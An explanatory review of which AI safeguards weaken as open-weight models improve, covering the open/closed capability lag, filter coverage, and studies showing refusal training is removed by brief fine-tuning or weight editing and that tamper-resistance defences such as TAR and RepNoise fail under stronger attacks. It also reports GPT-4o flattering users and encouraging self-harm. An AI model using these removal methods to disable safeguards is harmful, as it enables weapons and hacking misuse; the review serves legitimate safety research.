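# Which AI safeguards erode as openly available models grow more capable

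## What does it mean for a safeguard to erode as open models improve?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, limit or reveal harmful use of artificial intelligence. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons. Providers screen what users type, governments restrict sales of advanced chips, and firms that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Several of these measures depend on a company running the model on its own machines and being able to see what people do with it. That isn't the case with open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, alter and run unobserved.

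A safeguard erodes when better open-weight models reduce the protection it gives. Some safeguards erode as these models improve, while others keep working and a few may become more protective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

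### Weights, fine-tuning and who runs the model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, and Moonshot has published all of them.

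Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, but someone else could fine-tune it on requests for weapon designs, each paired with a helpful answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used only 51 such pairs to strip the safeguards from models in Meta's Llama family.

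Users can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives access only through an app or a programming interface. Most open-weight models are not open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code. This makes the models harder to reproduce but does much less to prevent misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model. Licence terms do little to restore control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

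A hosted model is any model, open or closed, that runs on a provider's machines, where the provider can filter and log its use. The largest open models are usually hosted. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a July 2026 letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group that speaks for start-ups, argues that people will ordinarily reach the biggest open models through cloud companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit the rate of requests. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised AI chips, hardware that few people own. But a customer can also rent bare hardware and run the model without a provider's filter, or look for a host that does not filter.

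Bengio and colleagues describe three differences between open and closed models: people can remove an open model's safeguards more easily, its developer has a harder time monitoring use, and nobody can take back a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the third difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delist a dangerous model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

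### Where each safeguard acts

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who downloads the weights can spend as long as they like trying to undo these safeguards. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails.

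Filters and monitoring are safeguards added around a hosted model. A filter is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. Monitoring tracks a user's activity over time, which can catch things a filter misses, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps. It also lets the provider close the user's account. A developer can ship a filter along with open weights, but the user can switch it off.

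Other safeguards work on a model's output. Detectors estimate from statistical patterns whether a person or a machine made a text, image or recording. Watermarks are hidden patterns that the generator adds, such as a slight bias in word choice or faint changes to pixels or sound waves. Provenance records are data attached to a file, often with a digital signature, that state how it was made. These measures mostly reveal AI use rather than prevent it. A detector's false positive rate, the share of human-made items it wrongly flags, matters a great deal.

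Compute controls limit who can obtain or use the chips needed to train and run large models, for instance through export rules or mechanisms that check what a chip is running.

The remaining class of safeguards operates outside any model and includes DNA synthesis screening, software patches, two-step logins, offline backups and vaccine stockpiles. These defences act on the attack itself, whichever model helped to plan it. Bengio and colleagues discuss them as part of societal resilience and add that there is little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI-enabled harm in particular.

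Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control over deployment they need, and that ordering predicts much of the erosion. Removing knowledge from a model needs no control after release, filters need some, and shutting out malicious users needs complete control. Casper and colleagues leave filters off their list of safeguards distinctively relevant to open-weight models because users can trivially disable them. That is reasonable for a developer deciding how to release a model, but it would be too narrow for judging safeguards in general, since filters still apply to everyone who uses a hosted model, including many users of open models.

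### Four ways a better open model affects a safeguard

A more capable open model can be the model a safeguard is applied to, a tool for attacking safeguards on other systems, a substitute for a safeguarded model, or a tool for defenders. The same release can fill all four roles, and they don't all affect safeguards in the same direction.

When the open model is itself what is being safeguarded, its refusal training or gaps in knowledge must withstand users who try to undo them. These safeguards might be harder or easier to undo in a more capable model than in its predecessor, but anyone who succeeds will gain access to greater capabilities.

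Open models also help people attack the safeguards on other models. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users may be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones. Finding those flaws directly in a closed model is harder because its provider monitors and controls access. Some methods of constructing a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse) require access to a model's weights. Open models can also weaken safeguards on a closed model's output, for example by rewording a watermarked essay.

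A safeguard can erode through substitution, without anyone attacking it. If an open model can do the job, someone who wants to misuse AI has no reason to use a hosted model with a filter. The filter may work as well as ever, but fewer of the people it is meant to stop encounter it. How far this goes depends on the job. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks in July 2026. The model never managed to run code of its choice on a target system, and it typically got about halfway through a simulated attack on a network. However, it completed that attack in one attempt out of ten, and until then only closed models had completed it at all. For a would-be attacker, Kimi K3 was a poor substitute for a closed model on some tasks and an unreliable but real one on others.

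Defenders can download the same files. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, the most credible near-term role for open models is to do parts of the work: making a first pass over possible flaws, drafting patches, and analysing private code that its owner cannot send to an outside company. But a cheaper model that reports more false alarms can cost more in checking than it saves in searching. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than two hundred signatories, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, and argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Many of the signatories sell or build on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument still has force, but comparable models can leave one side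 with an advantage, because a tool that finds flaws helps whoever acts on them first. Bengio and colleagues regard the balance between offence and defence as an open question.

### Measuring protection

To compare safeguards as different as a filter and a vaccine stockpile, one needs a common measure. A simple one is:

protection = coverage × share of harmful use stopped

Coverage is the share of capable harmful use that passes through the safeguard. The other factor is the share of that use which the safeguard stops. Harmful use is "capable" only if the model can provide real help, so someone who asks a weak model for help with a bioweapon and gets nonsense does not count.

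Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, and every model good enough to help with some particular harm is hosted behind it. Of 1,000 serious attempts, the filter stops 990. Now suppose an open model becomes good enough, and only 400 of the 1,000 attempts still pass through the filter. It stops 396 of them. The remaining 604 attempts go ahead, 600 of them on the open model, where the provider can't see them. The filter itself hasn't changed, and it would still stop 99% of harmful requests in a test. These numbers, and the ones in the table, are invented for illustration.

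| Invented case | Coverage | Share stopped | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capable models are behind the filter | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| An open model draws most harmful use away | 40% | 99% | 39.6% |
| The provider then improves the filter | 40% | 99.9% | 39.96% |
| More hosts adopt the original filter | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Half of the blocked users succeed on an open model instead | 40% | 49.5% | 19.8% |

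Protection can never exceed coverage, the share of users whose requests pass through the filter, so when coverage is low, improving the filter itself adds almost no protection. Raising coverage by ten percentage points then helps far more than cutting the filter's failures tenfold. A refusal also only stops someone who then gives up or fails elsewhere, and as open alternatives improve, blocked users will more often try again with one of them. Filter tests don't count these retries, so they overstate protection even among the users the filter covers.

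The same two factors apply to the other classes of safeguard. Every download of a model with refusal training includes that training, so coverage within that model is complete and any loss of protection is a drop in the share stopped. For watermarks, coverage is the share of harmful AI-made content that comes from generators that add them. For DNA screening, it is the share of dangerous orders that reach a firm that screens, which the choice of AI model does not directly affect.

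A safeguard falls when better open models lower this product, holds when they leave it roughly unchanged, and rises when they increase it. A safeguard can therefore improve technically and still fall. If a filter improves from stopping 90% of what it covers to stopping 99%, but its coverage drops from 100% to 40%, protection goes from 90% to about 40%. A filter that gets worse because its provider neglects it also provides less protection, but that loss does not count as erosion by open models.

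The measure's weak point is that nobody can observe coverage well. Providers cannot see use on private machines, and Casper and colleagues list tracking how open models spread as a problem in its own right. Experiments can measure the share stopped under test conditions, but coverage usually has to be inferred.

### Breaking more easily, or guarding something more dangerous

A headline such as "safeguards fail on the newest open model" could mean either that the safeguard has become easier to remove, or that it is as easy to remove as it was a year ago, but from a model with far more knowledge.

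Dombrowski and colleagues provide a way to tell these apart. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with openly harmful requests. They calculate this product before and after removing the safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. They measure accuracy by which of the four answer letters the model rates most likely, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap widened as the models got larger.

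In another invented example, a small model has 40% accuracy and complies with 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 95% after. The product of accuracy and compliance rises from 2% to 38%. For a large model with 80% accuracy and the same compliance rates, it rises from 4% to 76%. The increase is twice as large, 72 points instead of 36, although the safeguard was no easier to remove. The product is a crude measure, since guessing among four answers already gives 25% accuracy and a high quiz score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a working weapon. But accuracy and compliance are available separately, and only a change in compliance would show that the safeguard had weakened.

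Protection, as defined above, does not measure the difference in danger. Total harm depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success does. If protection stays at 40% while the damage per successful attempt doubles, total harm doubles even though the safeguard has not eroded. Better open models can also increase the number of attempts by letting amateurs do what used to take an expert. A safeguard may therefore be inadequate even if it does not erode, and a developer who judges each release only by the risk it adds to what is already public can miss this. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one release at a time can compound into a large one.

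## How far do open models trail closed ones?

A filter on a closed model loses some of its coverage once an open-weight model can do the same job. According to most estimates from 2025 and 2026, open-weight models match the capabilities of closed models three to seven months later. This lag is longer, perhaps eight to ten months, on tests whose questions developers haven't seen. Models small enough to run on a home computer match the best closed models within about a year, at least on public tests.

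### Dating a capability

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) works poorly for comparing models over several years, because the best models soon all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. An open model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

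*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with a similar index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on release day and grows daily until a stronger open model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. For misuse, Kimi's shorter lag matters more, since an attacker can download either model.

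Epoch AI's own estimates average over longer periods. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). At times there was no lag, such as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, since January. This is weak evidence that the lag had widened, because four months lies inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging across scores to averaging across days.

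The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recomputes the index each time. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. If Epoch instead requires its best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag is six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

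The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

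Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on 70 short hacking tasks and just under seven months on multi-step simulated network attacks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the actual lag may be slightly shorter.

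### Public and private tests

All the index figures probably understate the lag, because open models trail further behind on private benchmarks, whose tasks the evaluator keeps secret. The lag on a benchmark can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. By this measure, open models in 2026 are roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

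*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model with GPT-5.5 on two programming tests that show how large the gap between open and closed models can be.

| Test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in well-known software | 75% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 42% | 78% |

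Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more heavily towards public tests. They may train on tasks that closely resemble those tests, or leave some of the test questions in the training data. Someone planning a real attack needs help with a problem that no developer has tuned a model for, so the figure from private tests is probably the better guide to misuse.

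Some of the difference may come from the testing, though. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. That can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. Developers of closed models have also had access to parts of some supposedly private tests, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

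Open models seem to fall further behind on long, difficult tasks, whether or not the questions are public. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

On such tasks, models can succeed once long before they succeed reliably. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a hard hacking test. Closed models first solved parts of it in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, released in July, has now solved parts of it too. Measured by first success, the lag was about half a year. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack only once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber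 Capabilities* (2026).

A model's first success matters more than its reliability when an attacker can afford to retry and can fail unnoticed. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46 in computing. If Kimi K3 cost about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, nine failures might end the attack, so the lag in reliability matters more there.

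### Closed models that nobody can use yet

These estimates count from a closed model's release or public testing, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Raschka's estimate of a 175-day lag for Amazon's Ergo counts from the release of Fable 5. Counted from the supposed end of Mythos's training, the lag would be 289 days.

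AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, but the extra months help defenders only if the developer shares the model early. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic restricted access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

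### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each opened by a closed model with a new kind of ability, and find that open models take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), open models overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six. AISI's results also suggest that the gap is shrinking. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking.

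The trend rests on only three eras, and it compares open models with the closed models that began each era, although better closed models are out by the time open models catch up. Results from the 17 benchmarks also contradict the trend. On those benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI cautions that its narrower gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

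The measured lag depends heavily on the benchmark. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then did the same with 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag, based on a different index, was 93 days. A lag of four to ten months is a better assumption for planning safeguards than either trend. Chip controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could also change the lag.

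### From the data centre to a home computer

Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A 35-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about 18 gigabytes, which fits on such a card.

In an August 2025 study reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated that open models able to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

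Newer figures are less encouraging for people who run models at home. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor 23 points below. These gaps are in index points, not months, and the processor may be a data-centre chip that costs far more than a gaming card. Still, the best models that fit on one chip remain well behind the frontier.

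Epoch's scores show when one level of general ability reached each of the three stages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 145 points in March 2025. An open Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters reached that level 116 days later, and the hosted version of an Alibaba model small enough to run on a gaming card reached it after 331 days. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the dates could easily shift by a few months. The table shows this alongside the ability to build software attacks without help.

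| Stage | General ability, about 145 points | Building software attacks unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Large open model | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Model for one gaming card | Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | Around March 2027, if the last step again takes seven months |

The 2027 date is a projection and may well be too early, because building an attack is the kind of long task on which weaker models fall behind. GLM-5.3's place in the table rests on the judgement of Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that competes with open models. But Ament, Edelman and Barry also got the model to build working attacks on the Firefox browser (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). GLM-5.3 reached this ability about four months after Mythos Preview. That is compatible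 with Barry's lag of six to seven months, because a model can acquire an ability before it matches the leader's overall score.

### Which safeguards lose coverage at each stage

As long as only closed models have a capability, their developers' filters and monitoring cover almost everyone who uses it. In a restricted release, such as Mythos Preview's, the developer also chooses who gets an account.

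Once a large open model matches a capability of closed models, the safeguards on closed models lose coverage of that capability, although they still cover whatever closed models have gained since. A filter on the newest closed model therefore fully covers only roughly the last four to ten months of progress. Watermarks that a provider adds on its own servers lose coverage in the same way. Safeguards in the open model's weights then matter more, but users can try to undo them. Because the model still needs data-centre hardware, cloud companies' customer checks, hosts' filters and chip controls keep some coverage.

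Once a model with the capability can run on a gaming graphics card, people who run it at home can also avoid the cloud company's checks, the host's filters and controls on data-centre chips. Many people will still use hosted models because they are faster and better, and the filters there will stop some of them. A determined attacker who runs the model at home faces only the safeguards in the weights and the defences outside the model.

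## Does refusal training become harder to remove in larger models?

Refusal training, the most common safeguard in a model's weights, is about as easy to remove from a large model as from a small one. Researchers have removed refusals from models with as many as a trillion parameters. In models with up to 405 billion, this mostly caused little loss of ability. But larger models contain more knowledge, so users can get more information from them once the refusals are removed.

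### Why refusal is easy to undo

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Refusal training comes later and is far shorter. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing such requests. This adds a thin layer of behaviour but leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the weights.

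After Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model they tested, its compliance with openly harmful biology requests rose from 3% to 80%. It still answered 85% of their biology questions correctly, the same as before.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give a more mathematical reason. The weights of a pretrained model are already close to good settings for most new tasks, so fine-tuning needs to change them only slightly. This is why a hospital can adapt an open model with little training, and why adapting the model to answer harmful requests takes just as little.

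Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405B model on 50 harmless examples, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 3% to 60%, even though some of those examples were refusals.

### Knowledge and compliance at each size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models from 1 billion (1B) to 405B parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. The table shows their biology results before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The last two columns show accuracy multiplied by compliance, their estimate of effective dangerous capability.

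| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Dangerous capability before | Dangerous capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 15% | 64% |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 38% | 23% |
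| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 18% | 77% |

The accuracy column gives the score before fine-tuning. Afterwards, accuracy stayed within a point of that score in every model except the smallest Qwen, where it fell to 45%.

In the Llama family, dangerous capability after refusal training is removed rises from 33% in the 1B model to 68% in the 405B model. Greater knowledge explains a little under half of the increase. If the 405B model had complied as rarely as the 1B model did after fine-tuning, it would have scored 49%. The rest comes from higher compliance, which may partly reflect better writing. StrongREJECT, the program that judged the answers, gives higher scores to specific and convincing ones, so a small model that tries to help but produces nonsense can look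 as if it were still refusing.

Removing refusal training also raises compliance with harmful requests more in the larger Qwen models, but here mostly because those models refused more requests as released. The two smallest Qwen models complied with about three quarters of harmful requests before removal, so they had little refusal to remove. The 7B model complied with 43%, and the two largest with about a fifth. After removal, compliance is nearly the same in all the models from 7B upwards.

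The gap also does not widen at every step. It shrinks from 53 points for Llama 8B to 49 for the 70B model, because the 70B model refused less in the first place. With refusals removed, however, the 70B model is the more dangerous of the two. The figure after removal is therefore a better guide to risk than the gap. The figure before removal is a poor guide because it makes the 1B and 405B models look almost equally safe. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

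Removing refusal training did not take much more effort in larger models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples took between 4 and 24 steps, with no consistent trend by size in the Qwen family. The Llama 405B model took 20 steps and the Llama 1B model took 10. Each step needs more computing power in a larger model, but one machine with eight data-centre chips was enough even for the 405B model.

Fine-tuning also damaged larger models less. On harmless trivia questions, it lowered the quality of the 1B model's answers from 80% to 58%, but the 405B model's only from 97% to 92%. A second method, which edits the weights directly, left quality almost unchanged and raised compliance to at least 98% in every model from 7B to 72B. Dombrowski and colleagues could not make this method work on the compressed copy of the 405B model that fitted their hardware.

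### The worst case for 21 models

A failed attempt to remove refusals may only mean that the attacker chose poor settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. It tested 21 open models of up to 8B parameters, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, against nine methods. Two methods trained the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data, and one altered its internal signals while it was running.

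A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search would also select models that agree to everything but can no longer help with much. One Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the search didn't take ability into account.

Even with the limit, every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74, and the ordinary 7B and 8B models reached 0.86 to 0.90. Sophisticated attacks did only slightly better than simple ones. The most effective kind of tampering averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for the simplest fine-tuning on harmful data.

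Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. With the same kind of fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. With a second kind, the two Qwen models were almost level, at 0.88 and 0.89. These results are preliminary, since they cover one or two kinds of tampering and 30 settings instead of 40. But the larger models did not look more resistant, even though a lighter search should, if anything, have made them look that way.

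The 70B model may have scored higher than the 8B model because it gave better answers, not because its refusals were easier to remove. When Hossain and colleagues compared differently trained Llama models of the same size, refusal rates were similar and the higher scores seemed to come from better answers.

### Training a model to keep refusing

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning and finds two strategies. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, so that the attacker is left with a model that complies but is useless.

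The best-known defence is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data for several steps, then measures how harmful the result is. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage, and repeats this hundreds of times. A second training goal is meant to preserve performance on harmless text.

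TAR was one of the few defences that made a visible difference in TamperBench. It lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, which is still high. But even before any tampering, it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18%, a loss few developers would accept. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

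Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three 8B models. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, no better than guessing, but average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed at 0.70 or more. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

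### How weak tests made defences look durable

TAR had looked much stronger at first. Its developers reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and most of 28 simulated adversaries. Knight (2024) covered the work for WIRED in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran some of the original tests. It used the version of TAR meant to keep a model from regaining dangerous knowledge, because TAR's developers had reported only marginal success with refusal. In the original tests, two of three attacks had failed completely, and the third had brought the model to about 45% on a biology test where guessing earns 25%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, varying only the random choices made during training. In the most successful run of each attack, the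 model scored above 60%, close to its score before TAR.

The 28 adversaries were also less varied than the number suggests, since 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings. The main result was an average over all 28, but an attacker needs only one that works. Grading was another problem. An early version of TAR scored no better than chance when graded only on the first letter of each answer, but above 45% when people read the whole answer. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

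Qi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in RepNoise, a defence designed to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. The original tests of RepNoise involved no randomness, so repeating an attack would have given the same result every time. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as safe makers do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

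The time limit on a test attack matters a great deal for model defences, because a real attacker decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models of 7B or 8B parameters, continuing the same attack for three full passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. At the highest speed, the defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finally scored 0.515 to 0.527 on StrongREJECT, against 0.528 for the undefended one. This is probably because each defence protects the model only near its released weights or against a short simulated attack, and longer training moves the weights beyond that range.

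The one combination that held was a defence called VAA on the Zephyr-7B model, which stayed below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model started with 43% accuracy on general questions, against 66% without the defence, and three passes is still a limited attack. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but lost much of its ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

These defences are also vulnerable to attacks other than fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple attacks requiring few resources succeeded against two of the defences on 16% to 96% of harmful requests.

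### Whether a higher cost still helps

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people, and argue that resistance to fine-tuning is worth having against accidents. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and that keeping safeguards intact through harmless modifications would be progress.

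There is some evidence for this. Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster to resist this attack reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness afterwards from 0.56 to 0.07. Harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack with every tuned defence. Protection against accidents isn't assured either, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid another defence, RepNoise.

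Defenses like TAR seem to add little work for a motivated attacker. In one comparison by Rosati and colleagues, an undefended Llama model needed 20 training steps to score above 60% on a test of dangerous biology, while a model defended with TAR needed 66, about three times as many but still very few.

The paper's own defence, SpecDef, rescales parts of the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. At high enough strength, it stopped every standard attack tested, with almost no loss of ability. But the paper also proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, along with a broad class of other defences that work by slowing training. The computation required grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so making the defence a thousand times stronger adds relatively little computation for the attacker. SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, one of the main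 reasons to use an open model.

The argument that making refusals harder to remove deters misuse is also weak because most people who misuse a model don't have to remove them themselves. One skilled person can do it and publish the modified model for everyone else to download. A modest increase in difficulty should deter casual users, but only if they can't easily find a modified copy. The defences are more clearly useful for preventing accidents, such as a company unknowingly removing a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service.

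Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest open ones. The 405B model has about a seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3, and researchers tested most of the defences only on models of 8B or less. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, so removal is possible at that scale. Removal may be harder or do more damage to the model at that size, but the trend up to 405B gives no sign of either.

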